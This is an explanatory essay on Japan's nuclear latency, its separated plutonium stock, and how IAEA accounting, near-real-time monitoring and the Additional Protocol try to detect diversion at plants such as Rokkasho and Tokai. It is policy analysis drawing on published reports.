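# Japan's nuclear safeguards and transparency, and what they suggest for national AI programmes

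## What is nuclear latency, and why did Japan's need explaining?

Nuclear latency is the technical ability of a state without nuclear weapons to build them fairly quickly. Japan is the usual example. It has run a large civilian nuclear industry for decades, it owns more than 44 tonnes of plutonium, and its engineers know how to extract more. Japan has also renounced nuclear weapons. Its Atomic Energy Basic Act limits nuclear work to peaceful purposes, and it belongs to the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), in which all members except the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China promise not to acquire nuclear weapons. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check its nuclear material.

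A capability of this kind looks much the same from outside whatever its owner intends to do with it. A country that extracts plutonium for power stations ends up with material, plants and specialists that a weapons programme could also use. Japan therefore tried to reassure other states, through inspections, published accounts and political pledges, that it would not one day turn the capability against them. A state that could produce frontier-level AI quickly, but has not done so, may meet similar suspicion, and Japan offers a long record of one attempt to deal with it.

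### How plutonium comes out of spent fuel

Natural uranium is about 99.3 per cent uranium-238, which contributes little to the chain reaction in an ordinary power reactor. While the reactor runs, some uranium-238 atoms absorb a neutron and, after two radioactive decays, become plutonium-239, which fissions readily. Some of this plutonium fissions in the reactor, and the rest makes up roughly one per cent of the fuel's weight when operators remove it. The spent fuel is mostly uranium, with a few per cent of fission products so radioactive that anyone who handled it without heavy shielding would receive a lethal dose. This makes spent fuel a poor source of bomb material as it stands. Japan's spent fuel contained about 201 tonnes of plutonium at the end of 2025, according to *The Status Report on Plutonium Management in Japan* (Cabinet Office, 2026).

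Reprocessing takes that protection away. A plant cuts the fuel rods into short pieces and dissolves the fuel in nitric acid. It then mixes the solution with an organic solvent that takes up the uranium and plutonium and leaves the fission products behind. Further steps separate the plutonium from the uranium, producing a solution of plutonium nitrate. Japanese plants mix this with uranium and convert it into a mixed-oxide powder, the raw material of MOX fuel, which ordinary reactors can burn. Plutonium extracted from spent fuel is called "separated plutonium" until it goes back into a running reactor. Workers can handle it in glove boxes, and a small container can hold enough for a weapon.

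Japan's official reasons for reprocessing spent fuel are about energy and waste. The Japan Atomic Energy Commission's *White Paper on Nuclear Energy 2025* (2026) notes that the country has few energy resources and buys most of its uranium services abroad. The Commission estimates that a tonne of spent fuel yields about 100 kg of MOX fuel and 130 kg of fuel from recovered uranium. Reprocessing also cuts the volume of high-level waste to about a quarter, and shortens the time that waste takes to decay to the hazard of natural uranium from some 100,000 years to 8,000. These figures come from an advocate of reprocessing, but the civilian purpose is real.

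A weapons programme would need the same plant. The two routes differ only after the plutonium nitrate stage, when a bomb-maker would turn the plutonium into metal and cast it. In *Demystifying the Nuclear Threshold*, an essay for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Levite and Dalton (2026) list metal conversion and casting among the activities with few legitimate civilian uses, and add that no treaty bans them.

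Defenders of reprocessing have often replied that plutonium from power reactors makes bad bombs. They are partly right. Weapons designers prefer plutonium that is more than about 93 per cent plutonium-239, which is made by taking fuel out of the reactor early. Power companies leave fuel in for years, and some of the plutonium-239 absorbs more neutrons and becomes heavier isotopes. In Japan's domestic stock, the readily fissile isotopes (239 and 241) make up 6,637 kg out of 9,911 kg, or 67 per cent. Much of the rest is plutonium-240, which fissions spontaneously and releases neutrons. These can start the chain reaction before the explosives have finished squeezing the core, and the bomb then blows itself apart early. Other isotopes add unwanted heat.

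Weapons experts still worry about reactor-grade plutonium, because a bomb that detonates early can still cause a nuclear explosion. The US Department of Energy concluded in 1997 that a state with only a first-generation design could count on a yield of one or a few kilotons from such plutonium, and that advanced designers could do much better. In 1977 the United States disclosed that it had exploded a device made with reactor-grade plutonium in 1962. It never published the exact isotopic mix, and sceptics doubt that the material was as poorly suited to weapons as the plutonium that modern power reactors discharge. The IAEA applies one figure to practically all plutonium, whatever its grade.

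### Forty-four tonnes, divided by eight kilograms

The IAEA defines a "significant quantity" as the amount of material from which it assumes a state could make one bomb, which is 8 kg for plutonium. Japan's separated plutonium came to 44.4 tonnes at the end of 2025, or 5,550 significant quantities. Most of this is in Britain (21.7 tonnes) and France (12.8 tonnes), where Japanese power companies had sent spent fuel for reprocessing. The 9.9 tonnes inside Japan come to about 1,240 significant quantities.

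Neither number is a count of bombs that Japan could build. Two nuclear-armed states hold 78 per cent of the plutonium on their territory, and Japan could not retrieve it against their will. Most of the stock in Japan is MOX powder and finished fuel assemblies, so Japan would have to remove the uranium and convert the plutonium to metal before using it in a bomb. This would delay Japan more than stop it, since the IAEA estimates that such a conversion takes weeks. Inspectors also monitor the material, so a government that wanted to use it would have to evade or expel them.

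Levite and Dalton say a nuclear weapon capability requires fissile material, a working warhead, a delivery vehicle, armed forces trained and organised to use the weapon, and a political strategy. Analysts tend to measure the fissile material because that is easiest, which Levite and Dalton warn can produce very misleading results. A smaller problem is that the IAEA's figure of 8 kg of plutonium per bomb is a deliberately cautious convention. The Nagasaki bomb held about 6 kg, so a competent designer might need less than 8 kg, though a beginner who lost a lot of plutonium in the workshop might need more.

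Even a small fraction of the plutonium in Japan would matter if it went missing. One per cent is 99 kg, or twelve significant quantities, so a neighbour gets little comfort from hearing that nearly all of it is where it should be.

### Latency, hedging and the threshold

Levite and Dalton complain that writers on nuclear proliferation often use "latency" and "hedging" interchangeably, and propose sorting states by both time and intent.

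- Latency is the unintended build-up of advanced nuclear capabilities in the course of peaceful or other military work, without any plan to create a weapons option. On their rough scale such a state is more than two years from a weapon.
- Hedging is a strategy. The state develops the capabilities it would need and chooses to hold back for the time being, at a distance of more than six months.
- A threshold state has everything in place to build a first nuclear device some three to six months after its leaders give the order. It also has a plan for doing so and some idea of how to profit politically from its position.

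They compare the three to stages of a climb. On the lower slopes, nobody can tell people out for a walk from people bound for the summit. The hedger has bought ropes and stopped at the first cliffs. The threshold state has camped just below the peak.

Levite and Dalton write that Japan has had many of the necessary technical capabilities since the 1970s and could probably develop nuclear weapons "within a matter of months". They find little public evidence of active plans, though they note that Tokyo is reviewing its three non-nuclear principles of not possessing, producing or admitting nuclear weapons. Japan fits their own scale badly. The short timeline puts it somewhere near the threshold, but as far as outsiders can see, its intent is only that of a latent state, and latent states are supposed to be years away from a weapon. The essay gives no step-by-step estimate to support "months",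 so the phrase is best read as an informed judgment, and a contestable one given how much of the work would lie outside the fuel cycle.

Other scholars leave intent out of the definition. Matthew Fuhrmann and Benjamin Tkach, whose 2015 dataset on nuclear latency Levite and Dalton cite, classified states by whether they had plants for enriching uranium or reprocessing spent fuel. This broader sense is more useful for Japan because it separates capability, which outsiders can largely measure, from motive, which they cannot. Latency then means only the technical ability, and hedging means deliberately maintaining or building that ability to keep a weapons option open. By these definitions, hardly anyone disputes Japan's latency, but people disagree about whether Japan is hedging.

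### The programme, the treaty and the umbrella

Japan began reprocessing in 1977 at a pilot-scale plant in Tokai, north-east of Tokyo, which has since closed. Planners wanted the plutonium for fast reactors, a type that can produce more fissile material than it consumes. Their prototype, Monju, started up in 1994, leaked sodium coolant the next year and barely ran again, and the government abandoned it in 2016. That left MOX fuel for ordinary reactors as the main use for plutonium. Future supplies were to come from a much bigger plant at Rokkasho, in the northern prefecture of Aomori. According to Suzuki's *Rokkasho redux* (2023), construction there began in 1993 and was due to end in 1997, but trial runs between 2006 and 2008 revealed technical problems. In August 2024 the operator, Japan Nuclear Fuel Limited, announced the 27th postponement. The regulator's unfinished review of the plant's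 earthquake design was one main cause, according to the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *Japan's Rokkasho reprocessing plant delayed until at least 2027* (2024). The deadline is now the end of March 2027, but it looks doubtful. In May 2026 Aomori's governor predicted that completion "will definitely be delayed" again, while the government's chief spokesman insisted that the date stood, according to Jiji Press' *Japan Faces Tough Road Ahead over N-Fuel Reprocessing Plant* (2026). The Atomic Energy Commission's white paper, published a month later, kept to the official schedule.

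The plant would not start operating as soon as it is completed. The International Panel on Fissile Materials' *Rokkasho costs rise again* (2025) puts the first shearing of fuel in the second half of fiscal 2027, which runs from October 2027 to March 2028. The panel's *New provisional operation plan for Rokkasho* (2026) summarises the operator's January 2026 plan, under which the plant would extract its first 0.6 tonnes of plutonium in those months. By fiscal 2030 it would treat 400 tonnes of spent fuel and extract 3.2 tonnes of plutonium a year. Each tonne of fuel would therefore yield 8 kg of plutonium, which is one significant quantity, so the plant would extract 400 significant quantities a year. Its maximum capacity is 800 tonnes of fuel a year, according to the operator's figure in Nuclear Engineering International. Japan is not currently separating plutonium, and it separated none in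 2025.

Japan was the only state without nuclear weapons to have built an industrial-scale reprocessing plant, as Masako Toki of the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies noted in a paper written after the failed NPT review conference of 2005. Her account of how Japan joined the treaty explains some of the suspicion. Japan signed in 1970 but did not ratify until 1976. Many Japanese objected to a treaty that let five countries keep their nuclear weapons and forbade them to everyone else, and there was a limited internal debate about whether Japan might one day want its own. Japan also delayed signing until the United States promised not to interfere with its reprocessing plans. Two decades later, when members were deciding whether to make the treaty permanent, a Japanese official explained that it had seemed better not to declare that Japan would "give up our nuclear option forever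 and ever". A suspicious reader would take this as an open admission of hedging. Yet Japan supported the permanent extension, and a 1995 study by its Defense Agency concluded that going nuclear would only harm the country's security, not least by starting an arms race with China.

The treaty allows its non-nuclear members a great deal of nuclear capability. It forbids them to "manufacture or otherwise acquire" nuclear weapons but does not define manufacture, and a member can withdraw on about ninety days' notice. Levite and Dalton argue that the negotiators knowingly accepted this because some governments would renounce the bomb only if they could keep the means to reconsider in an emergency. A stockpile of plutonium under inspection is therefore legal, and Japan's compliance with the treaty is, by itself, little evidence of how close it is to a weapon.

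The United States has promised to defend Japan, with nuclear weapons if necessary, and Japan's defence policy has explicitly relied on this "nuclear umbrella" since 1976. The umbrella removes much of the reason for a Japanese bomb, but it also makes Japanese restraint depend partly on how far Tokyo trusts the American promise. According to Levite and Dalton, doubts about such promises are making nuclear options more attractive to several US allies in Europe and Asia. Judging Japan's intentions therefore requires watching the state of the alliance as well as Japan's plutonium.

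### What a worried observer wants to know

An official in Beijing, Seoul or Washington who has to decide how much to worry about all this first needs to know what exists: how much separated plutonium Japan has, where it is and in what form, which plants could make more, and whether Japan has anything it hasn't declared. The official then needs to know whether anyone has diverted any of it, meaning moved it out of civilian use and towards a weapon. Inspectors and published accounts can help a good deal in answering both questions.

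The official's last question is how much warning there would be if a Japanese government changed its mind, and there is less help with this one. Levite and Dalton point out that the IAEA's remit covers fissile material and the activities around it, and that no international body has a standing mandate to look for warhead design or delivery systems. Analysts usually measure warning by "breakout time", the time a state would need to produce one significant quantity after deciding to build a weapon. For Japan that time is already zero, so any warning would have to come from later steps, such as refusing to admit inspectors, converting MOX to metal or working on a device, or from politics in Tokyo.

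## How do inspectors check that Japan's plutonium stays in civilian use?

Inspectors check mostly by auditing. Japan sends the IAEA accounts of its nuclear material, and the agency's inspectors compare them with what they find in the plants, measure some of the material themselves, and use seals and cameras to keep track of the rest. This works well for objects that can be counted, such as the fuel assemblies at a reactor, but less well in a reprocessing plant, where plutonium runs through pipes and tanks in solution and nobody can measure it exactly. At the Rokkasho reprocessing plant, the ordinary measurement error over a year at full output would come to about ten bombs' worth of plutonium. The IAEA and Japan have installed a great deal of extra equipment to make up for this, but critics doubt that it is enough.

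### From Canadian uranium to everything in the country

Japan accepted inspection long before it joined the NPT. In 1959 it concluded the IAEA's first safeguards agreement, which covered natural uranium that Canada was supplying for a research reactor. In 1963 the United States agreed to let the IAEA check American nuclear supplies to Japan, and inspectors made their first visits the next year (Goto 2012, *Japan's Role as Leader for Nuclear Nonproliferation*). Canada and Britain made similar arrangements in 1966 and 1967.

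Each of these agreements covered only one supplier's goods. The NPT required broader safeguards, and after ratifying it in 1976 Japan negotiated a comprehensive agreement with the IAEA, which came into force on 2 December 1977. These "full-scope safeguards" cover all nuclear material in peaceful activities in Japan, wherever the material came from. In practice, inspectors worked from what Japan declared, and looking for undeclared material or activities became a serious part of their job only with the Additional Protocol.

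Under the agreement, inspectors can warn other governments early enough for them to react if Japan starts putting its plutonium into a weapon, but the IAEA cannot stop Japan from doing so. The risk of early discovery is supposed to deter a government from trying. The IAEA aims to detect the loss of one significant quantity (8 kg) of separated plutonium within a month, which is about how long it would take to convert it to metal. The goal is three months for plutonium still inside spent fuel, and a year for natural or low-enriched uranium.

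### Keeping the books

Plant operators do the first part of the work, because Japanese law requires every licence holder to account for its nuclear material. Each plant has one or more "material balance areas", zones drawn so that operators can measure whatever crosses the boundary. In a reprocessing plant, one area typically covers the spent-fuel ponds and the cells where machines cut up and dissolve the fuel, another covers chemical separation, and a third covers the store of plutonium solution.

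For each area, the operator files reports of every change in the inventory, a list of what it found at its last physical stocktaking, and a balance that compares the two. The reports go to Japan's regulator, the Nuclear Regulation Authority, which forwards them to the Nuclear Material Control Center, a foundation with about 160 staff and mostly public funding. The center looks for mistakes and compares each report with those from other sites. If one plant reports shipping 50 kg, for example, the receiving plant should report the same amount. The Foreign Ministry then sends the corrected reports to the IAEA in Vienna. The regulator's *Comprehensive Summary of Safeguards in Japan* (2019) describes this system. Operators filed 4,958 reports in 2025, according to the regulator's findings for that year, though 3,750 were half-yearly returns from users who hold at most a few hundred grams of uranium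 or thorium.

The operator normally does a physical stocktaking once a year. It moves as much material as possible from the process equipment into tanks or containers where staff can measure it, cleans the equipment, and measures everything. At a large plant this takes about a week.

Inspectors then check the operator's figures. According to a brochure from the Nuclear Material Control Center, they audit the books, count items and check their identity numbers, attach or remove seals, measure the radiation coming from containers, and take samples. The radiation measurements are quick but fairly rough. Chemical analysis is much more accurate, but it is slow and uses up the sample. Japanese government inspectors accompany the IAEA inspectors, carry out essentially the same checks, and take their own samples. This gives Japan a second set of results, but a sceptical neighbouring country will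 care mainly about the IAEA's.

Seals and cameras save inspectors from repeating measurements. If an inspector measures and seals a canister of plutonium, and the seal is intact a year later, the old measurement still holds. Inspectors can also use this equipment where they cannot take measurements. After the Fukushima accident of 2011, inspectors had re-verified all the material at the Fukushima Daiichi power station by the end of 2014 except that in units 1 to 3, where the radiation is too strong for anyone to approach the damaged cores. The IAEA watches those units with surveillance and monitoring equipment instead.

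### When the sum does not come to zero

At the end of each period the operator works out a simple sum for each area:

MUF = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

MUF stands for "material unaccounted for". Suppose a plant starts the year with 500 kg of plutonium, receives 3,000 kg, ships out 2,900 kg, and finds 590 kg at the stocktaking. According to its books, it should have 600 kg, so the MUF is 10 kg.

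In a plant that handles liquids and powders, the material unaccounted for (MUF) is almost never exactly zero, and it can be negative. Every weighing and analysis is slightly off. Powder settles in the corners and pores of equipment, which engineers call "hold-up". Some plutonium leaves in waste that is very hard to measure, and clerks make mistakes. Theft or diversion would also produce a positive MUF, and the figure alone does not show which of these is responsible. A MUF of 10 kg therefore doesn't prove that anyone has taken 10 kg, and plutonium could have been taken even if the MUF is zero. Japan publishes its MUF figures, which are easy to misread for this reason.

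Statisticians therefore ask whether a MUF is larger than measurement error alone would plausibly produce. The typical size of that error is the standard deviation of the balance, σ. If nobody has taken anything, an alarm set at 1.645σ will still go off for one balance in twenty. A real loss of 1.645σ would set it off only half the time, because measurement error is as likely to hide part of the loss as to exaggerate it. A loss must be at least 3.29σ, twice the alarm level, to have a 95 per cent chance of detection.

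The two percentages come from a group of outside experts that advises the IAEA. In the 1970s the group recommended a detection probability of 90 to 95 per cent and a false-alarm rate below 5 per cent. Kuperman, Sokolow and Lyman (2014), in *Can the IAEA Safeguard Fuel-Cycle Facilities?*, explain why the IAEA cannot simply make the alarm more sensitive. A lower threshold catches more diversions but also produces more false alarms. False alarms interrupt the plant's work, and past experience suggests that operators who hear too many start to ignore the alarm or switch it off. A false alarm from the IAEA also wrongly suggests that a member state may be making a bomb.

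### The Rokkasho problem

Rokkasho's full yearly load of spent fuel would contain about 8 tonnes of plutonium. The IAEA expects an uncertainty of 1 per cent in a reprocessing plant's material balance, which for Rokkasho would be 80 kg, or ten significant quantities. With σ at 80 kg, the alarm threshold would have to be about 132 kg, and the chance of an alarm would depend on the size of the loss as follows.

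| Plutonium removed over a year | Significant quantities | Chance that the alarm sounds |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 5% (a false alarm) |
| 8 kg | 1 | 6% |
| 80 kg | 10 | 26% |
| 132 kg | about 16 | 50% |
| 263 kg | about 33 | 95% |

The second row shows a serious weakness in the checks, since someone who took a bomb's worth of plutonium over the year would barely change the odds of an alarm.

The physicist Marvin Miller of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology made this argument in a 1990 paper for the Nuclear Control Institute, a Washington group that campaigned against civilian plutonium. He put the threshold for Rokkasho at 246 kg, implying he assumed a slightly smaller flow of plutonium. Lyman (2005), in *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran And Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion?*, revisited Miller's argument and found that the IAEA's expected uncertainty was still 1 per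 cent in 2001. The argument does not depend much on the exact figures. If the plant's measurements had half the standard uncertainty, the detectable loss at full output would still be about 130 kg. At the standard uncertainty, if Rokkasho extracts only 3.2 tonnes a year, as its operator plans for fiscal 2030, the figure is about 105 kg, or thirteen significant quantities.

To have a 95 per cent chance of detecting the loss of 8 kg in an annual balance, the plant would need a σ of about 2.4 kg. That is 0.03 per cent of the yearly flow, about thirty times better than the standard, and no one claims to be near it.

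The IAEA acknowledged that it could not meet its own goal at large plants, and for a time it used a looser one, the "accountancy verification goal", based on what measurement could achieve. Lyman notes that the term is missing from the IAEA's revised criteria of 1991 and from its 2001 glossary. Some people took the omission as a tightening of standards, but he suspects that it hid an embarrassment.

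### Two discrepancies at Tokai

Japan has had two well-known plutonium shortfalls, both at Tokai. Lyman gives the amount of each and presents neither as diversion. Both shortfalls show how long a discrepancy can last and how hard it is to clear up.

One arose at the Plutonium Fuel Production Facility, which made MOX fuel from 1988. Its operator, the state-owned Power Reactor and Nuclear Fuel Development Corporation, soon noticed that an unusual amount of powder was sticking inside the gloveboxes, the sealed cabinets in which staff handle plutonium. With specialists from Los Alamos, the American weapons laboratory, it built an instrument that measured the powder in place by its radiation, with an uncertainty of about 15 per cent. By 1994 the MUF had reached about 69 kg, and 15 per cent of that is about 10 kg. So even if all 69 kg was stuck in the gloveboxes, the measurements could not rule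 out that enough plutonium for a bomb was missing.

The IAEA asked the operator to cut open the gloveboxes, take out the powder and analyse it chemically. The operator refused, and the dispute stayed unresolved until the Nuclear Control Institute made it public in 1994. The operator then shut the plant, recovered the powder, and installed new gloveboxes and better instruments at a cost of about $100 million. In November 1996 it announced that the MUF was below 10 kg. This resolved the dispute, since most of the missing plutonium turned up where the operator had always said it was. But the resolution took a campaign group's disclosure and more than two further years, while the goal was to detect a loss within a month. The remainder could still have exceeded one significant quantity.

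The other discrepancy concerned the Tokai reprocessing plant. In January 2003 Japan said that since 1977 the plant had measured 206 kg less plutonium than it should have received. This was about 25 significant quantities and nearly 3 per cent of all the plutonium that had supposedly gone through the plant. The figure was a "shipper–receiver difference" rather than a MUF. Nobody can weigh the plutonium inside a spent fuel assembly, so the power company calculates it from the fuel's history in the reactor. The reprocessing plant makes the first proper measurement after dissolving the fuel. If the power company's calculation was too high, some plutonium will appear to be missing even though it never existed.

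A few months later Japan attributed 106 kg of the 206 kg to high-level liquid waste, 12 kg to the leftover metal cladding of the fuel rods, and 29 kg to radioactive decay, since plutonium-241 turns into americium-241 with a half-life of about fourteen years. That left 59 kg unexplained, still more than seven significant quantities. Lyman doubted that anyone could know the figures so precisely, because instruments measure plutonium in cladding and waste poorly. His doubt is reasonable, although the explanations are physically ordinary and each must account for some of the missing plutonium.

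Later work on the plant's records supports the idea that calculation was part of the problem. Ehinger and Johnson (2009), in *Lessons Learned in International Safeguards*, a report for the US Department of Energy, say that studies of Tokai's data found errors that were consistently in one direction for each type of reactor. The IAEA responded by comparing the reprocessing plant's measurements with the fuel manufacturer's data, leaving out the power company's calculation. In June 2004 it told its governing board that it had found no sign that Japan had diverted any safeguarded material during 2003.

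### What the designers of Rokkasho's safeguards added

The builders of the Tokai plant had not planned for safeguards instruments, so engineers had to fit them in later, and some proved unusable. Japan and the IAEA tried to start earlier with Rokkasho. From 1988 to 1992, Japan paid much of the cost of LASCAR (for "large scale reprocessing"), a forum in which more than 50 specialists from five countries, the IAEA and the European Commission worked out how to inspect a plant of Rokkasho's size.

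One of their recommendations was near-real-time accounting, which means calculating the plutonium balance every few days instead of once a year. If Rokkasho operated 200 days a year, it would handle about 400 kg of plutonium in ten days. One per cent of that is 4 kg, so the detectable loss would fall from 263 kg to about 13 kg. Miller calculated that weekly balances would reduce it to roughly one significant quantity.

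Operators can't empty a large plant every week, so they have to estimate how much plutonium is inside the running equipment, which adds an error of its own. Rokkasho's operator built scale models of its extraction columns and its plutonium evaporator to learn how to make these estimates. Inspectors planned to check the plant's inventory about every ten days, at times when most of the plutonium would be in tanks they could measure. Slow theft is a further problem, because somebody who removed 1 kg in each ten-day period would have 20 kg after a year's running. Analysts can look for a run of small losses, but a slightly misread tank gives the same pattern.

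The first accurate measurement of plutonium at Rokkasho takes place in the tank that receives the dissolved fuel. Instruments there bubble air through tubes and calculate the depth of the liquid from the pressure. The operator and the IAEA had trouble with this tank during early testing, when engineers found that sheaths around the tubes were trapping air and causing false readings. The operator had to cut the sheaths away at great expense, because otherwise the error would have affected every plutonium balance.

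Process monitoring is meant to catch what the accounts miss. The plant's control system covers hundreds of vessels, and the IAEA judged that slightly fewer than 100 of them mattered for safeguards. Instruments measure the level, density and temperature of the liquid in important tanks, so that inspectors can see whether solution moves between them as the operator has declared. According to Ehinger and Johnson, the plant has more than 50 measuring or monitoring systems and about 70 cameras. The spent-fuel ponds have twelve cameras above the water and six below it, and radiation detectors in the canals show whether an assembly is going in or coming out. Inspectors can also make short-notice visits to selected points in the plant.

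Samples go to an on-site laboratory that the IAEA and the Nuclear Material Control Center have run together since 2005. Most travel there from the process through pneumatic tubes, and a tracking system checks that each vial is genuine and comes from the right vessel. The two organisations sometimes analyse samples jointly and sometimes separately, but each evaluates the results independently. The laboratory produces results quickly and reduces the cost of shipping radioactive samples to Austria.

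Sharing equipment has a drawback, since the state is both the IAEA's partner and the party under inspection. Ehinger and Johnson list precautions against this, such as requiring the operator to make its declaration before it or the government sees the IAEA's data, so that the operator can't adjust its figures to match. They also report that most of the shared systems at first had little or no protection against tampering, and that adding it later was expensive. They recommend that each party have its own instruments at future plants wherever possible.

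Japan has had the chance to apply these lessons from the start at the MOX fuel plant that the operator is building beside Rokkasho. The Nuclear Material Control Center worked on automatic instruments to measure and monitor both powder and finished assemblies. Japan's envoy Shimizu (2026), in *Statement by Minister SHIMIZU Chitaru at the IAEA Board of Governors Meeting*, described equipment that runs without an inspector present and transmits its data remotely, and cited it as an example of designing safeguards into a plant. It will take some years of production to see whether the equipment also prevents the build-up of powder that caused the trouble at Tokai.

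### How much inspection Japan absorbs

The IAEA spends an unusually large share of its time on Japan. *New Ambitions, Old Obstacles* (Green and Furukawa, 2000) said the agency spent more time and money on Japan's nuclear programmes than on any other country's because of the amount of material involved. *Japan's Plutonium Reprocessing Dilemma* (Arms Control Today, 2005) cited an estimate from Japan's power companies that the country accounted for 20 to 30 per cent of all IAEA inspection activity. The regulator's summary, updated in 2021, still said that Japan received more IAEA verification in the field than any other country.

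The best recent figures on inspection effort are for Japan's own inspectors, who spent 1,954 person-days on inspections in 2025, up from 1,912 the year before. Three reprocessing facilities took 717 of these days, or 37 per cent, although none of them is reprocessing fuel. The 58 power-reactor facilities took only 183. Reactors hold most of Japan's plutonium, but it is inside spent fuel, which inspectors can count. These figures don't measure the IAEA's own effort, but they are a fair guide to where it goes, since Japan's inspectors mostly work alongside the agency's.

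Japan's regulator concluded that licence holders had properly accounted for and controlled all nuclear material in the country in 2025. A suspicious government is unlikely to rely on Japan's assessment of itself. The person-days of inspection are better evidence, because they show how much access Japan gives inspectors.

### Is it enough?

The system's critics and designers agree that verification measurements cannot statistically reveal the diversion of one significant quantity from a plant like Rokkasho. Ehinger and Johnson write that specialists always knew this and added the other measures because of it. Critics and designers disagree about how much those measures help.

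Defenders of the safeguards have a good practical argument that anyone stealing plutonium from Rokkasho would have to do more than hide the loss from the annual balance. They would also have to get the material past cameras and radiation detectors, and keep the readings of many connected tanks consistent with each other for as long as the theft went on. Ehinger and Johnson make a similar point about a small German plant, where inspectors copied readings by hand from the recorders of 25 tanks, and the operator would have needed great effort to falsify them all. Green and Furukawa thought in 2000 that the IAEA would almost certainly discover a diversion in Japan, but they were writing before the larger Tokai discrepancy came out.

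Critics reply that nobody has quantified this extra protection. Lyman observed that no report he had seen on Rokkasho claimed that the IAEA could meet its detection goals there. Kuperman and colleagues, who include Lyman and so are not an independent source, add that cameras and seals cannot cover many parts of a reprocessing plant because there are too many pipes, valves, pumps and tanks. Lyman's best evidence is a leak at Britain's Thorp reprocessing plant, where a broken pipe released solution containing about 190 kg of plutonium. The loss went unnoticed for some eight months, until the accounts showed it in March 2005, although the operator had earlier described the plant's near-real-time accounting as fully operational. The comparison with Rokkasho is imperfect, because the inspectors at Thorp were European and Rokkasho has its own, more elaborate system. But the leak contained nearly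 24 significant quantities of plutonium, and the goal is to detect the loss of one within a month.

The IAEA also looks at the country as a whole. A state that secretly diverted plutonium would need a hidden site to turn it into a weapon, so once the agency is satisfied that a country has no undeclared activities, it may reduce some routine checks at declared plants and rely more on random inspections. Japan has been under this arrangement, called "integrated safeguards", since 2004, and Rokkasho since 2008. Kuperman and colleagues object that the arrangement assumes inspectors can find every hidden plant and that nobody would ship the plutonium to a second country. They support the search for hidden plants but do not want it to replace good accounting.

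According to Lyman, members of the team that designed Rokkasho's safeguards said the most important factor in their success was the cooperation of the operator and the Japanese government. Lyman infers that even the best equipment would probably fail in a country that did not want it to work. Even with Japan's cooperation, the system has not yet been tested at commercial scale, because Rokkasho has run only in trials.

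The critics' numbers apply to an operating plant. Until Rokkasho opens, inspectors can count and seal most of the domestic stock, so they would probably notice quite soon if a government took a large amount. A government in a hurry would take it from this stock, which already contains tonnes of plutonium. Slow theft from a running plant would suit someone who needed secrecy for longer. Accounting is weakest there, so Japan's plutonium will be harder to account for once Rokkasho is running.

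## What did the Additional Protocol add, and why did Japan accept it early?

Plutonium accounting, however well Japan and the IAEA do it, covers only material that Japan has declared. A government that wanted a bomb could leave its declared stock alone and make more plutonium in an undeclared plant. The Additional Protocol gives inspectors more information and wider access so they can look for such a plant. The IAEA's board approved the model text in 1997, and Japan brought its own protocol into force in December 1999, before any other state with nuclear power stations.

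### What Iraq had hidden

In 1990 Iraq belonged to the NPT and had full-scope safeguards. Inspectors regularly visited Tuwaitha, a research centre near Baghdad, and found that the reactor fuel there matched Iraq's declarations. After Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991, the United Nations Security Council gave inspectors special powers to search the country. They discovered a large secret programme to enrich uranium by several methods and to design a weapon. Some of the work had taken place at Tuwaitha, in buildings that inspectors had no routine reason to enter.

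Iraq had broken its safeguards agreement, which required it to declare all its nuclear material, but inspectors had little means of finding out. On routine visits, they went to agreed points in declared plants and checked whether the state's declaration was correct. They could hardly test whether it was also complete, meaning that the state had left nothing out. The IAEA could ask for a "special inspection" elsewhere, but it needed grounds for suspicion and the state's agreement, which North Korea refused to give in 1993.

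The IAEA responded to Iraq with a reform plan called Programme 93+2, which began in 1993 and was supposed to take two years. Japan took part, and then joined the committee that negotiated the protocol's text in 1996 and 1997, according to the Japan Atomic Energy Agency's *Review and Analysis of Japan's efforts to Ensure Nuclear Non-proliferation*. The IAEA already had the legal authority for some of the reforms, but it needed new authority for wider declarations and access, so these went into the protocol. Each state concludes its own version with the IAEA, and the NPT does not require it to.

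### Declarations, short-notice visits and dust

A state with a protocol has to tell the IAEA about much more than its nuclear material. Its declarations cover:

- research on the fuel cycle that uses no nuclear material, if the government funds, authorises or controls it;
- the manufacture of listed equipment, such as rotor tubes for enrichment centrifuges, and the scale of production;
- the use and contents of every building on a nuclear site;
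- uranium mines, and exports of listed equipment and materials;
- approved plans for developing the fuel cycle over the next ten years.

These items matter because the research, manufacturing and construction needed for a secret plant leave traces before any uranium arrives. IAEA analysts can compare the state's declarations with satellite pictures, trade records and scientific papers, and ask about anything that doesn't fit. The ten-year plan gives them a baseline, so the state would need to explain a new enrichment hall that wasn't in it.

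Inspectors can also make visits called "complementary access". They normally give 24 hours' notice, or two hours if they are already at a nuclear site and want to see another building there. They may go to any place on a nuclear site to check for undeclared work. Elsewhere, they visit mainly to settle a question about the declarations or to take environmental samples.

Inspectors usually take a sample by wiping a surface with a cloth. Nuclear plants release tiny amounts of material however well they are sealed, and a laboratory can measure the isotopes in a single particle weighing a few trillionths of a gram. If a state has declared only low-enriched uranium and a particle turns out to be highly enriched, the state has to explain the difference. In 1992, inspectors found from such samples that North Korea's account of its plutonium production was wrong.

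The protocol does not allow inspections anywhere at any time. It forbids the IAEA from checking declarations "mechanistically or systematically", and a state may shield commercial secrets or sensitive designs during a visit. If a state cannot provide access to a location away from its nuclear sites, it may try to satisfy the IAEA by other means.

### What South Korea disclosed

South Korea signed its Additional Protocol in June 1999 and brought it into force in February 2004. That August, in connection with its first declaration, it told the IAEA that scientists at its state nuclear research institute had used lasers to enrich uranium in early 2000. They had enriched about 0.2 g, to an average of about 10 per cent and a maximum of 77 per cent. It then emerged that South Korean scientists had produced some 150 kg of uranium metal in the 1980s without declaring it, and had separated about 0.7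 g of plutonium in 1982.

The plutonium was less than a ten-thousandth of a significant quantity. The IAEA's director general, Mohamed ElBaradei, told the board that the quantities were not significant but that the nature of the work and the failure to report it were a matter of serious concern. The board agreed in November 2004 and did not send the case to the Security Council. South Korea maintained that the laser scientists had acted without the government's knowledge.

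This was partly due to the protocol. Inspectors were already suspicious because samples they took in Seoul in the late 1990s contained traces of plutonium that South Korea had not accounted for. They had also asked to see the laser laboratories, but South Korea had refused before the protocol took effect. Once it did, the government had to describe its research and could expect inspectors to visit where it was done.

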